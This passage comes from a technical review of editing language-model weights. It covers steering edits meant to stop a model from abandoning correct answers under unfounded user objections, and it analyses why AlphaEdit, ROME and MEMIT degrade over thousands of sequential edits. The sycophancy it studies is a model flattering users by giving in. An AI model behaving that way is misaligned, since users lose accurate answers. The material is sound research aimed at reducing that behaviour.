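Sharma and colleagues calculated correlations between overlap and the size of the spillover only for a different behaviour, declining requests. The correlations were 0.43 in Llama-3-8B, 0.21 in Mistral-7B and 0.16 in Gemma-2-9B. For sycophancy, the correlations calculated from their published results are 0.53, about zero and −0.35 for the same models, with 20 ordered pairs of categories in each. Which subspace they removed mattered far more than overlap, accounting for 92% of the variance in spillover in Llama, 75% in Mistral and 96% in Gemma.

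A likely reason is that the overlap scores and the interventions used different subspaces. Sharma and colleagues removed the decision directions before measuring overlap, but left them in the subspaces they removed from the activations. Removing a subspace that contains much of the decision to agree should affect every subject at once. Sharma and colleagues similarly argue that spillover depends on how close a subspace lies to the decision directions. This fits the Llama results well, since the maths and science subspaces were among the closest and removing them had the largest effects. In Gemma, the geography and opinion subspaces were about equally close (47° and 44°), but removing the opinion subspace had roughly five times the effect.

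Spillover between these categories isn't necessarily bad, because someone who wants a less sycophantic model would want the change to reach every subject. It would be more worrying if an edit also changed other behaviours, such as politeness or willingness to accept corrections, but the experiment did not test for that.

### A worked choice for sycophancy

Suppose an editor wants a model to keep a correct factual answer when a user disputes it without evidence.

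To edit how a model responds to mistaken objections, researchers can start with questions it answers correctly when nobody objects. They can then add a mistaken objection, sample several replies from the model itself, and pair one that keeps the answer with one that gives in. The paired replies need to match in length and tone, with activations recorded at the same kind of token. Several hundred pairs would be a reasonable start. In HeadEdit's test of sample size, which used another behaviour, 50 pairs already helped, but the gain became more stable at 400 to 550. Dividing the questions into training, tuning and test sets before writing the objections keeps variants of one question from ending up in two sets.

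**Neighbouring behaviours.** The most important test reverses the situation: the model's first answer is wrong and the user corrects it. Other tests should cover:

- true statements by the user that the model ought to agree with;
- matters of opinion, which moved along with facts in all three of Sharma and colleagues' models;
- questions about what a supplied document states, where the model should report the document even if it disagrees;
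- the politeness of its replies, ordinary factual questions and a maths test.

With 200 questions and an accuracy near 50%, the standard error is about 3.5 points. A two-point loss on valid corrections would be hard to detect, so this test needs more questions than the others.

The smallest edit to try is one direction, at the first token of the reply, with the weights unchanged. HeadEdit with r = 1 and α = 0.25 is a suitable first setting. He et al. found some benefit with one or two directions, but most of the benefit required four or eight. Adding directions can also increase spillover. When Sharma et al. went from two to three in Gemma-2-9B, again for declining requests, the effect on the target stayed about the same (4.3 and 4.2), but the average spillover rose from 3.8 to 5.1.

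The edit is worth comparing with a random direction scaled to change the logits by the same amount, and with a plain instruction to keep correct answers unless the user gives a reason to change them. The instruction is easy to try, but He and colleagues did not include one among their baselines. If the edited model also starts rejecting valid corrections, the direction probably represents stubbornness. The editor could then add pairs in which the good reply accepts a correction, and use the average difference over all pairs as the single direction. The contrast between holding firm and giving in would largely cancel out in that average. HeadEdit's usual directions would probably not help, because they capture what varies most between pairs, which is likely to be this contrast when both kinds of pairs are included.

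If the small edit works and the change has to be permanent, the next step would be to apply Steer2Edit to only the few attention heads with the largest |g|. Fine-tuning on the same pairs is the baseline to outperform, since LoRA-DPO reduced sycophancy more than HeadEdit in all three models.

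## What repeated edits do to the model

Edits that each do little harm can together ruin a model. When Ren and colleagues made 10 ROME edits to a reasoning model, its average accuracy on reasoning tests fell by 2.7 points. After 100 edits, accuracy was close to zero. The edits also stopped working. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, 36% of ROME edits succeeded when made singly, but after the whole sequence the model gave the new answer for only 1% of them.

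Some of this follows from leakage, which adds up over many edits while the keys drift away from those a method protects. AlphaEdit is a natural test case because Fang and colleagues designed it for long sequences of edits and reported that general abilities stayed stable up to 3,000 edits.

### Repeating the AlphaEdit experiments

Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, reran the official code on the three original models, with 2,000 edits in batches of 100. On CounterFact, their scores for edited prompts, paraphrases and neighbours were all within 1.1 points of the published ones. On ZsRE, the largest difference was 2.1 points.

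Fluency and consistency, two scores for longer text, did not match. Fluency measures the entropy of the model's text, which falls when the model repeats itself. Consistency measures how similar the model's text about the edited subject is to reference text.

| Model | Fluency, original | Fluency, rerun | Consistency, original | Consistency, rerun | Consistency, rerun before editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
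| Llama-3-8B | 622.5 | 569.5 | 32.4 | 3.4 | 3.6 |
| GPT-J | 618.5 | 522.5 | 42.1 | 15.4 | 14.9 |
| GPT2-XL | 597.9 | 547.0 | 39.4 | 2.6 | 2.9 |

The unedited models in the last column scored just as badly, so these numbers are not evidence that AlphaEdit damaged the text. For comparison, *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a consistency of 24.2 for an unedited Llama-3-8B.

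Suresh and Hariharan suspect a fault in the code that generates the text, which can misalign prompts of different lengths in the same batch. When they replaced that code and ran one prompt at a time, the unedited models' scores moved closer to the expected values. The edited models still wrote incoherently, which suggests that the edits damaged them, but the researchers could not rule out another fault in the code.

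### Newer models

They also made 2,000 CounterFact edits in each of five newer models:

| Model | Edited prompts, before | Edited prompts, after | Neighbours, before | Neighbours, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 15.7% | 99.8% | 84.0% | 80.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 11.2% | 97.5% | 87.1% | 66.5% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15.3% | 91.7% | 85.1% | 60.0% |
| Phi-3 (3.8B) | 46.4% | 48.9% | 54.5% | 49.7% |
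| Gemma-2-2B | 12.8% | 45.3% | 86.1% | 55.2% |

The Phi-3 result is weak evidence about AlphaEdit because both scores were close to chance before any edit. After "The capital of France is", the unedited model gave "Berlin" a slightly higher probability than "Paris". Suresh and Hariharan suggest that the cause may be Phi-3's fused matrices. That seems unlikely, because fusing stores several matrices as one without changing what the layer computes.

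The explanation for Gemma 2 is more plausible. This model normalises the MLP's output before adding it to the residual stream, so adding δ to the output does not add δ to the stream. That could make edits miss their targets, but it should not weaken the protection of old keys. If ΔW k = 0 for a protected key, neither the output nor its normalised version changes. The choice of layers may also have contributed, since Suresh and Hariharan picked them by a rule of thumb (15% to 30% of the way through the model).

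### From 2,000 to 10,000 edits

Llama-3.2-3B's score on MMLU fell from 0.54 to 0.09 after the same number of edits as in the table above, where it looks like a success. Its score on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages, fell from 0.58 to 0.07. Most of the loss on MMLU came in the first 1,000 edits, which contradicts Suresh and Hariharan's statement that no model showed the abrupt drop typical of older methods.

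Llama-3-8B withstood more edits. In HellaSwag, the model chooses the most sensible ending to a description. XSTest contains both dangerous requests and harmless ones that sound dangerous. All scores are F1 scores, for which 1 is perfect.

| Edits | BoolQ | HellaSwag | XSTest | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.79 | 0.43 | 0.84 | 0.61 |
| 1,000 | 0.83 | 0.39 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| 3,000 | 0.74 | 0.32 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
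| 4,000 | 0.69 | 0.32 | 0.79 | 0.53 |
| 5,000 | 0.61 | 0.11 | 0.84 | 0.52 |
| 6,000 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| 10,000 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.11 |

The final BoolQ score is far below what guessing would give, so the model had probably stopped producing valid answers. On XSTest, a model that treats every prompt the same way gets 0.33 if dangerous and harmless prompts are equally common and the score averages over both kinds. It is therefore unclear from the result whether the edited model answered dangerous requests, refused harmless ones or wrote nonsense. The other three models scored only 0.39 to 0.42 on XSTest before editing, so their scores had little room to fall, and the stability of those scores is not evidence of robustness.

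Suresh and Hariharan's CounterFact results at 5,000 edits look wrong. All four models they followed this far scored about 49% on edited prompts, which is chance level, but at 10,000 edits GPT-J was back at 97.8% and Llama-3-8B at 69.4%. Llama-3-8B also still scored 0.84 on XSTest and 0.86 on classifying the sentiment of film reviews at 5,000 edits. A fault in the CounterFact evaluation at that point seems more likely than four models collapsing and two recovering. The scores at 10,000 edits are more believable because Zhang and colleagues got similar ones. On paraphrases, they measured 56.9% for Llama-3-8B and 86.8% for GPT-J, compared with 60.8% and 89.7% in Suresh and Hariharan's reproduction.

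Suresh and Hariharan suggest that the edits may use up the directions AlphaEdit leaves free. The key lengths of the three original models fit this idea. GPT2-XL, whose keys have 6,400 dimensions, did worst of the three at 10,000 edits, followed by Llama-3-8B with 14,336 and GPT-J with 16,384. But running out of free directions can't explain the results for Llama-3.2-3B, which scored slightly lower than GPT2-XL at 10,000 edits and had lost its general abilities much earlier, while it was still learning nearly all the new facts.

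Batch size also matters, because making 10,000 edits in batches of 100 changes the weights 100 times, while making them one at a time changes them 10,000 times. In *Editing Large Language Models with Geometry-Aware Regularization*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that making 10,000 CounterFact edits one at a time with AlphaEdit reduced every score for Llama-3-8B to zero. Rounding may have contributed, because they stored the weights in bfloat16, which keeps only two or three significant digits. Each update then adds small rounding errors, and nothing keeps them out of the protected directions.

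### Changes that are large for their direction

Ren and colleagues propose a more general explanation for the damage. A layer's output hardly varies along some directions, so even a small edit can shift it along them by much more than its normal variation.

To measure this, they ran n = 100,000 texts through a model and recorded the output of each layer's second MLP matrix. They subtracted the average and made the resulting vectors h₁ to hₙ the columns of a matrix H. The singular value decomposition of H gives perpendicular directions u₁, u₂ and so on, each of length one. Each has a singular value σ_k, with

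σ_k² = (u_k·h₁)² + (u_k·h₂)² + … + (u_k·hₙ)²

Dividing by n and taking the square root gives the usual size of the output along u_k, which is σ_k/√n. If an edit changes the output by Δh, its component along u_k is c_k = u_k·Δh. The change relative to the usual size is therefore

R_k = |c_k| / (σ_k/√n) = √n|c_k| / σ_k

R_k is the change in a layer's output along direction k, divided by the output's usual size along that direction. A change of 0.01 gives R_k = 0.01 where the usual size is 1, but R_k = 10 where it is 0.001. If T edits of equal size all push the same way, R_k becomes T times as large as it was after one edit.

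In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the output has 4,096 dimensions. The effective rank, roughly the number of directions with substantial variation, was 3,249 at layer 5 and 1,023 at layer 31, the last layer. Ren and colleagues call this dimensional collapse. The term suits the last two layers, but the effective rank was above 75% of the maximum in all five layers they report from 5 to 25. AlphaEdit usually changes layers 4 to 8 in Llama-3-8B.

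The smallest singular values may not mean much, because rounding error could account for them. At layer 5, the largest singular value was 194 and the smallest was 0.0000034. With values as large as 194, single-precision arithmetic, the default in the software used, can produce rounding errors of about 0.00002. In five of the seven layers listed, the smallest value is below the rounding error possible for that layer.

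### Does this explain the lost abilities?

A large R_k does not by itself mean that the model behaves differently. Ren and colleagues say they do not assume that weak directions carry meaning or that edits concentrate there. Without these assumptions, their theorem shows only that a given change is larger relative to a smaller number. Suppose a neuron in a later layer takes input from two directions, each with a weight of 1. A change of 0.01 along either direction moves the neuron's input by 0.01, however much that direction usually varies. A change along the weak direction is more dangerous only if later layers amplify it, such as with a weight of 1,000.

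They correlated R_k with the success of the edits at nine stages of editing (a number inferred from their p-values). For MEMIT, the correlation was −0.96 with reliability and −0.73 with locality. For ROME, the correlations with all four standard scores were between −0.86 and −0.91. For AlphaEdit, no correlation was significant. Even the strong correlations are hard to interpret, because R_k and the damage both tend to grow with the number of edits.

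The measurements of single edits also look odd. At layer 30, the average length of Δh was 9.00 for AlphaEdit, MEMIT and ROME alike, and the three methods also agreed to two decimals at layers 10, 15, 20 and 25. At layer 31, the average was 0.05 for AlphaEdit, 0.03 for MEMIT and 0.53 for ROME. Layer 31's input includes layer 30's output, so a real change of that size should have carried over. Something common to all the runs, such as a difference in how the texts were processed before and after editing, may account for much of the measured change.

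R_k also describes a different space from the one AlphaEdit restricts. In a rank-one edit uvᵀ, AlphaEdit's projector restricts v, which lies in the key space (14,336 dimensions in Llama-3-8B). R_k depends on where the written vector u lies in the 4,096-dimensional output space. An edit can therefore satisfy AlphaEdit's constraint and still have a large R_k.

More direct evidence comes from Zhang and colleagues, who damaged Llama-3-8B's MLP matrices on purpose. They split each matrix into its own singular directions:

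W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

The terms are ordered from strongest to weakest. Random changes that read along strong directions sharply lowered scores on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, while changes of equal size that read along weak directions had little effect. The pattern was the same for changes that wrote along strong or weak directions.

This is evidence against weak directions being the main cause, although a matrix's weak directions may differ from those of its outputs. It also doesn't prove Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that the strong directions are unusually fragile. Changes along the strong read directions may alter the output more only because ordinary keys have larger components along them.

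### Keeping edits away from strong directions

Three recent methods keep edits away from strong directions, but they define these directions differently:

| Method | Directions it protects | What it restricts |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | All but the weakest directions of sample keys | What the edit reads |
| REVIVE | The strongest directions of the weight matrix | What the edit reads and writes |
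| SPHERE | The strongest read directions of the weight matrix | What the edit reads |
| GEDIT | The strongest directions of sample keys | What the edit reads |

**REVIVE**, by Zhang and colleagues, takes an edit from any other method and removes every part that reads or writes along a protected direction. Suppose W has two perpendicular pairs of directions with singular values 3 and 1. The first pair has 75% of the total, so a threshold of 70% protects it. In these directions, the edit changes as follows:

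```
| a  b |        | 0  0 |
| c  d |   →    | 0  d |
```

These are the results for Llama-3-8B after 10,000 CounterFact edits in batches of 100:

| Method | Paraphrases | Neighbours | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 9.4% | 89.7% | 24.2 |
| MEMIT | 55.0% | 48.1% | 4.4 |
| MEMIT with REVIVE | 84.6% | 62.2% | 29.4 |
| AlphaEdit | 56.9% | 52.3% | 4.3 |
| AlphaEdit with REVIVE | 90.1% | 60.2% | 32.7 |

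With REVIVE, the edited models kept an average of 86% of their GLUE performance. Without it, MEMIT's scores were near zero after 3,000 edits, and AlphaEdit's collapsed after 8,000. REVIVE restricts edits to the weaker directions of W, where R_k would probably be largest, yet the models kept more of their general abilities. They still lost nearly 30 points on neighbouring facts.

**SPHERE** starts from the angles between the rows of W. Liu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Energy-Regularized Sequential Model Editing on Hyperspheres*, scale each row to length one, which places it on a sphere, and compute an energy that rises when rows crowd together:

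energy = sum over pairs of rows of 1 / (distance between them)ˢ

With s = 2, two rows at 60° are 1 apart and contribute 1 to the energy, while two opposite rows are 2 apart and contribute ¼. During 5,000 ZsRE edits with six methods, sudden changes in the energy accompanied drops in performance. Liu, Gu and colleagues also prove, for small edits and perpendicular inputs of length one, that a large change in energy means the outputs must change by at least a certain amount. The reverse does not hold, because doubling W doubles every output but leaves the energy the same.

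To keep the rows spread out, SPHERE multiplies each edit by I − αUUᵀ, where the columns of U are the strongest read directions of W. Setting α to 1 removes these directions from the edit, and smaller values only weaken them. After 15,000 CounterFact edits to Llama-3-8B, AlphaEdit produced the right answer on 4.4% of edited prompts. Adding SPHERE raised this to 52.9%, and the model kept its original performance on four general tests, including school maths and BoolQ. But accuracy on neighbouring facts was only 5.0%, down from 18.1% before editing. The projection takes 3% to 7% of the editing time.

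**GEDIT**, by Liu, Liu and colleagues, constrains edits using the keys. It finds the directions that account for a chosen share of the variation in keys from Wikipedia, such as 85%, and prevents edits from responding to them. Among the remaining directions, it penalises edits more in those where ordinary keys vary more, whereas AlphaEdit treats all its permitted directions alike.

As with MEMIT, a single GEDIT edit achieves a share E/(1 + E) of the intended shift, where E is large if the key lies along directions that other keys rarely use. GEDIT also adjusts the strength of the penalty for each fact so that E is the same for all of them. With E = 2, each edit achieves two thirds of its intended shift. This strengthens hard edits and reduces the damage from easy ones.

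When Liu, Liu and colleagues added only the protection of strong key directions to AlphaEdit, its success rate after 10,000 single edits to Llama-3-8B rose from zero to 77.8%. Adding only the adaptive penalty delayed the collapse from 2,000 edits to 5,000 but did not prevent it. In GPT-J, accuracy on neighbouring facts was 14.3% before editing, 3.6% after AlphaEdit and 6.1% after the full method, GEDIT. A model edited with GEDIT can therefore also keep working through thousands of edits but lose most of its accuracy on neighbouring facts.

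### Retrieval instead of edits

If the goal is only to supply new facts, the weights can stay as they are. Ren and colleagues tested SCR, which stores facts as text, looks up the relevant ones for each question and adds them to the prompt. These are the results for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B on ZsRE after the whole sequence of edits:

| Method | Edited prompts | Paraphrases | Locality | Inferences |
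|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 3.0% | 3.0% | 15.5% | 4.4% |
| ROME | 1.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| AlphaEdit | 46.0% | 35.0% | 8.0% | 7.6% |
| SCR | 90.0% | 90.0% | 15.5% | 45.3% |

SCR outperformed every weight edit tested on ZsRE, and it was the best method in nearly all settings on a dataset about events. Locality was the same as before editing, as expected if SCR doesn't affect unrelated prompts. After a weight edit, this model could produce the right next token, but its reasoning then often went back to the old fact.

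Retrieval slows down every answer because the model has to search the store and read a longer prompt, while a weight edit adds no such delay. SCR also got more than half of the inferences wrong, and retrieval can fail when a question depends on a fact without mentioning its subject.

For some purposes, retrieval is not a substitute for editing. It cannot erase knowledge, because anyone with the weights can run the model without the retrieval store. It also offers no obvious way to reduce sycophancy, which is a problem with how the model responds to pressure rather than which facts it has.

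### When to stop and roll back

Someone who does edit the weights repeatedly needs to run tests after every batch, and should set the limits beforehand. The test set for a single fact is a starting point, but a long series also needs:

- a fixed sample of the earliest edits and a random sample of all the others, because success on the latest batch can hide the loss of older ones;
- several general tests on which the unedited model does well, since a score that starts near chance can't fall much;
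- dangerous and harmless requests, with refusals counted separately for each.

Measuring the weights as well takes little extra work, but the choice of measure matters. Zhang and colleagues tracked two norms of one matrix during MEMIT edits to GPT-J. After 2,000 edits, the sum of the absolute weights had only doubled, while the square root of the sum of squares had grown 53 times, so a few weights must have become very large. Xu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Constraining Sequential Model Editing with Editing Anchor Compression*, found that the sum of the absolute weights in GPT2-XL rose by 317% with ROME and 61% with MEMIT, but by at most 0.27% with fine-tuning. However, a stable norm doesn't guarantee that the model is undamaged. In tests by Liu, Gu and colleagues, fine-tuning reduced Llama-3-8B's accuracy on neighbouring facts to almost zero.

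Weight measures may also detect the damage too late. When Zhang and colleagues made 2,000 MEMIT edits to Llama-3-8B, performance deteriorated rapidly after about 1,000 edits, but the similarity between the strongest parts of the original and edited matrices did not drop sharply until about 1,500. The decision to stop editing should therefore depend mainly on how the model behaves.

In Suresh and Hariharan's reproduction of AlphaEdit, stopping once both BoolQ and MMLU were more than 10% below their original scores would have ended the editing of Llama-3-8B at 4,000 edits, before the collapse between 5,000 and 6,000. XSTest alone would have been a poor guide, because it crossed the same limit after 1,000 edits, returned to its original score at 5,000 and then collapsed. Tests every 1,000 edits are too far apart to show where a sudden failure begins, so a quick test after each batch of 100 and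 a fuller one every 500 would be safer.

Rolling back is simple if the editor saves the edited matrices after each batch that passes. AlphaEdit changes five matrices in Llama-3-8B, and each saved copy of them takes about 590 megabytes at two bytes per weight. Subtracting an old edit from the current weights is not equivalent to restoring a saved copy, because the editor computed the later edits on a model that already contained the old one.

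After a rollback, the editor can split the failed batch to look for a few harmful edits. If smaller batches also fail, the model has probably reached its limit with that method. The editor could then return to the original weights and apply all the facts still needed in fewer, larger batches. This needs testing too, because larger batches helped AlphaEdit in Llama-3-8B on CounterFact, but in GPT2-XL on ZsRE its success fell from 64.3% with single edits to 35.4% with batches of 200. Any facts that still don't fit can go into a retrieval store.
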